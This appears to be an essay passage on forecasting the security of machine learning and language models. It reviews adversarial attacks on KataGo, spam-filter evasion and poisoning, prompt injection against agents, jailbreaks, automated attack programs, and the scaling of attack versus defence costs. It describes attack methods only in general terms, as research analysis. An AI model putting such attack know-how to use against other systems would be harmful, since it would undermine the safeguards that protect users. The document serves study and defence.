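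A more capable model might also be an exception to the pattern. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research group FAR.AI, tests this possibility with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. An opposing program trained with less than 14% of KataGo's computing power beat it in 97% of games. KataGo was a hard target because its purpose is to beat opponents. The result shows that superhuman skill at a task doesn't guarantee robustness at it. It is weaker evidence about a system with broad abilities, which might notice that an opponent was doing something strange.

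### Three objections to the record

Hindsight is the most serious problem with judging forecasts from this record, because researchers now cite the 2006 taxonomy rather than workshop papers that warned of attacks that never came. *2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges a similar problem with grading modern predictions, which is that people who publish notable short-term predictions are more likely than others to expect impressive AI.

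The record does contain misses. Nelson and colleagues hoped that large query counts would be evidence of security, and Graham thought padding wouldn't get spam past filters. But somebody who knew the outcome chose those examples too. A fairer procedure would separate the choice of predictions from the scoring:

1. Choose the sources by a rule, such as every paper from a particular security workshop up to 2013, whether or not anyone has cited it since.
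2. Have two people independently copy out every statement about future attacks or defences.
3. For each statement, write down what would make it true and by what date, then publish the list.
4. Give the list to other people to score, together with a simple rival forecast, such as "the attacks common this year will be the common ones in five years".

The third step is the weakest because most early predictions have no deadline. Whoever writes the list has to supply one, and a person who knows when jailbreaks appeared may unintentionally choose a generous one. Having a language model set the deadlines wouldn't help, because its training data include the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns about related leaks in tests of AI forecasters. The best remedy is probably to give every prediction the same deadline, say ten years after publication, even though this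 will be unfair to some.

A different objection is that the early researchers helped to make their own predictions come true. They trained students, organised the workshops and supplied the names that later researchers used. The US standards institute NIST sorts attacks on classifiers into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, which matches the Berkeley papers partly because NIST inherited their terms. The objection is strong for laboratory demonstrations, which exist because somebody thought the topic worth studying. It is much weaker for crimes, because the spammers who reported spam to Gmail as legitimate and the companies that opened false accounts to copy Claude had their own reasons. If only attacks by such people count, the record stays strong for evasion but becomes quite thin for poisoning.

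The last objection is that machine learning is a single technology, so a pattern within it may have one cause that somebody eventually removes. Other areas of security could enlarge the sample, but their records differ. The FAR.AI article notes that conventional software has become much more secure. Major operating systems almost certainly still contain flaws that would let a stranger take over a machine, but most attackers can't find them. Cryptography has done better still, with some ciphers surviving decades of expert attack, while spam has persisted. Forecasters can therefore agree on every fact about the past twenty years and still disagree about whether language models will follow the path of ciphers or of spam.

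A small sample also makes confident forecasters look better than they are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a forecaster who assumes one side will win an even election and bases every other prediction on that result. That forecaster ranks first half the time. Ten predictions that all assume models will stay easy to fool are likewise close to one bet, so ten successes would be weaker evidence of skill than they seem.

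### Forecasts now waiting for an answer

In a December 2025 post about the security of its Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved and compared it with scams and social engineering. No event can confirm that a problem will never be solved, and "fully solved" is vague in the same way as Gates's promise about spam. A complete solution could refute the statement, but OpenAI risked little by making it. The statement has held so far. In OpenAI's own tests in October 2026, some indirect injections still worked against GPT-6 Sol.

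A falsifiable version might predict that, before the end of 2027, at least one general-purpose agent that reads strangers' text and can send messages will get through a public competition without a successful injection. The competition would have to offer at least $40,000 in prizes and let entrants adapt their attacks. A forecaster who gave this prediction a 5% chance would get a Brier score of 0.0025 if no agent succeeded and about 0.90 if one did.

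In March 2023, FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI, 45% that it would be solved afterwards and 35% that it never would be. "Solved" meant that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause catastrophic outcomes. The group intended this as a low bar, so an attacker could still trick a system out of some resources or even take temporary control of it, provided that the damage wasn't permanent and such exploits eventually ran out. This definition is much more useful than "fully solved", but two of the three outcomes may take decades to settle, and "never" can't be confirmed at all. The forecast also depends on when transformative AI arrives, which people could dispute too.

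Metaculus asked a narrower question, *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* In one snapshot, 77 forecasters put the middle half of the probability between July 2024 and July 2029, with a median of August 2026. That date has passed. The best RobustBench model still misclassifies about a quarter of pictures after small changes, and unrestricted adversaries are harder to resist. The forecast put half the probability after August 2026, so it isn't wrong yet, but it will look considerably worse if image recognition still isn't robust by July 2029.

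The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, from April 2025, came with a separate security forecast that used a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND to rate how well a company protects its models. The scenario placed the leading American developer at only the second level in early 2026, and had China steal the parameters of its best model in February 2027, two months from now. The distillation campaigns wouldn't count as such a theft, because they copied a model's abilities without taking its parameters. A real theft might also stay secret for years, since both the thief and the victim could have reasons to hide it. Checking the security level would take an outside audit with published results.

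State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a related forecast that an AI-led cyberattack will steal a closed model's complete weights (parameters). The forecast has a fixed grading date, but people could dispute whether an attack was "AI-led", because investigators may not be able to tell how much of it a person directed.

Asking better forecasters may not make security forecasts much more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that subject experts and people with outstanding forecasting records did about equally well on 38 questions from a tournament that began in 2022, all of which resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had clear questions to answer, which most security forecasts lack.

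### When AI does the attacking and the repairing

All the evidence comes from a period when people did most of the work of both attack and defence. People found the good words, designed the defences and wrote most of the successful jailbreaks. If AI takes over this work, the pace will change, and the balance between attackers and defenders may change too.

In Anthropic's September 2026 tests, a newer attacking program succeeded against Claude Opus 5 more than thirty times as often as an older one did on the same coding scenarios. The model hadn't changed, so a forecast of its security based on the older program's results would have been badly wrong once the newer one existed. AI can help invent attack methods. Gwern's directory of work on adversarial examples lists *Claudini*, a 2026 paper by Panfilov and colleagues on automated research that discovered attack algorithms better than the previous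 best.

Defenders can run the same programs before they release a model. In those tests, the newer program never succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 itself. That is encouraging, but an older model handled most of the requests, possibly including the most dangerous ones.

AI is better suited to repairing ordinary software than to repairing models. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA finished a competition in which automated systems searched large programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The finalists found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43. After such a repair, a computer can run the old attack again and check that the program still does its job. A developer who trains a language model to resist a prompt injection can check that the same text now fails, but a reworded version may still work. The training may also have made the model worse at something nobody tested.

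Whether automation favours the defender depends partly on how costs grow. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied this with language models that classified spam. They trained models of different sizes to resist attacks and measured how much computing a gradient attack then needed to succeed 2% of the time. The relation has roughly the form

attack cost ∝ (defence cost)ˢ

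If s is 1, doubling the defender's spending forces the attacker to spend twice as much. If s is 0.5, the defender has to spend a hundred times as much to make the attacker spend ten times as much. Howe and colleagues found that the attacker had the advantage for every model they studied, but larger models gained more from the training, so the defender might eventually gain the advantage. The result covers only one family of small models and only attacks that search for strings of tokens. For attacks in ordinary language, the nearest evidence comes from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, where the number of successes kept rising in step with the number of attempts.

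An attacker with a good program still needs only one success, and the defender still has to release a model before most attackers can try it. Faster work on both sides doesn't change who moves first, but it could change how long a weakness lasts. If a company can find a jailbreak in an hour and retrain its screening classifier the same day, a method that would once have worked for months may stop working before its inventor can sell it. Open-weight models don't get this benefit, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

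Mathematical proof could do more to end the cycle of publishing defences and then breaking them. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes how forecasts of AI capability from January 2026 were out of date within months, as AI proved dozens of specialised theorems. A system that can prove hard theorems might also prove that a defence works. But it would need a precise statement to prove, and nobody has written one for the requirement that a model never help with a dangerous project, however the user describes it.

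The ordinary software around an agent is a better candidate for proof. For example, a proof that no text from an outsider's email can cause the program to send a file would be about code and permissions, so it would hold however persuasive the email was.
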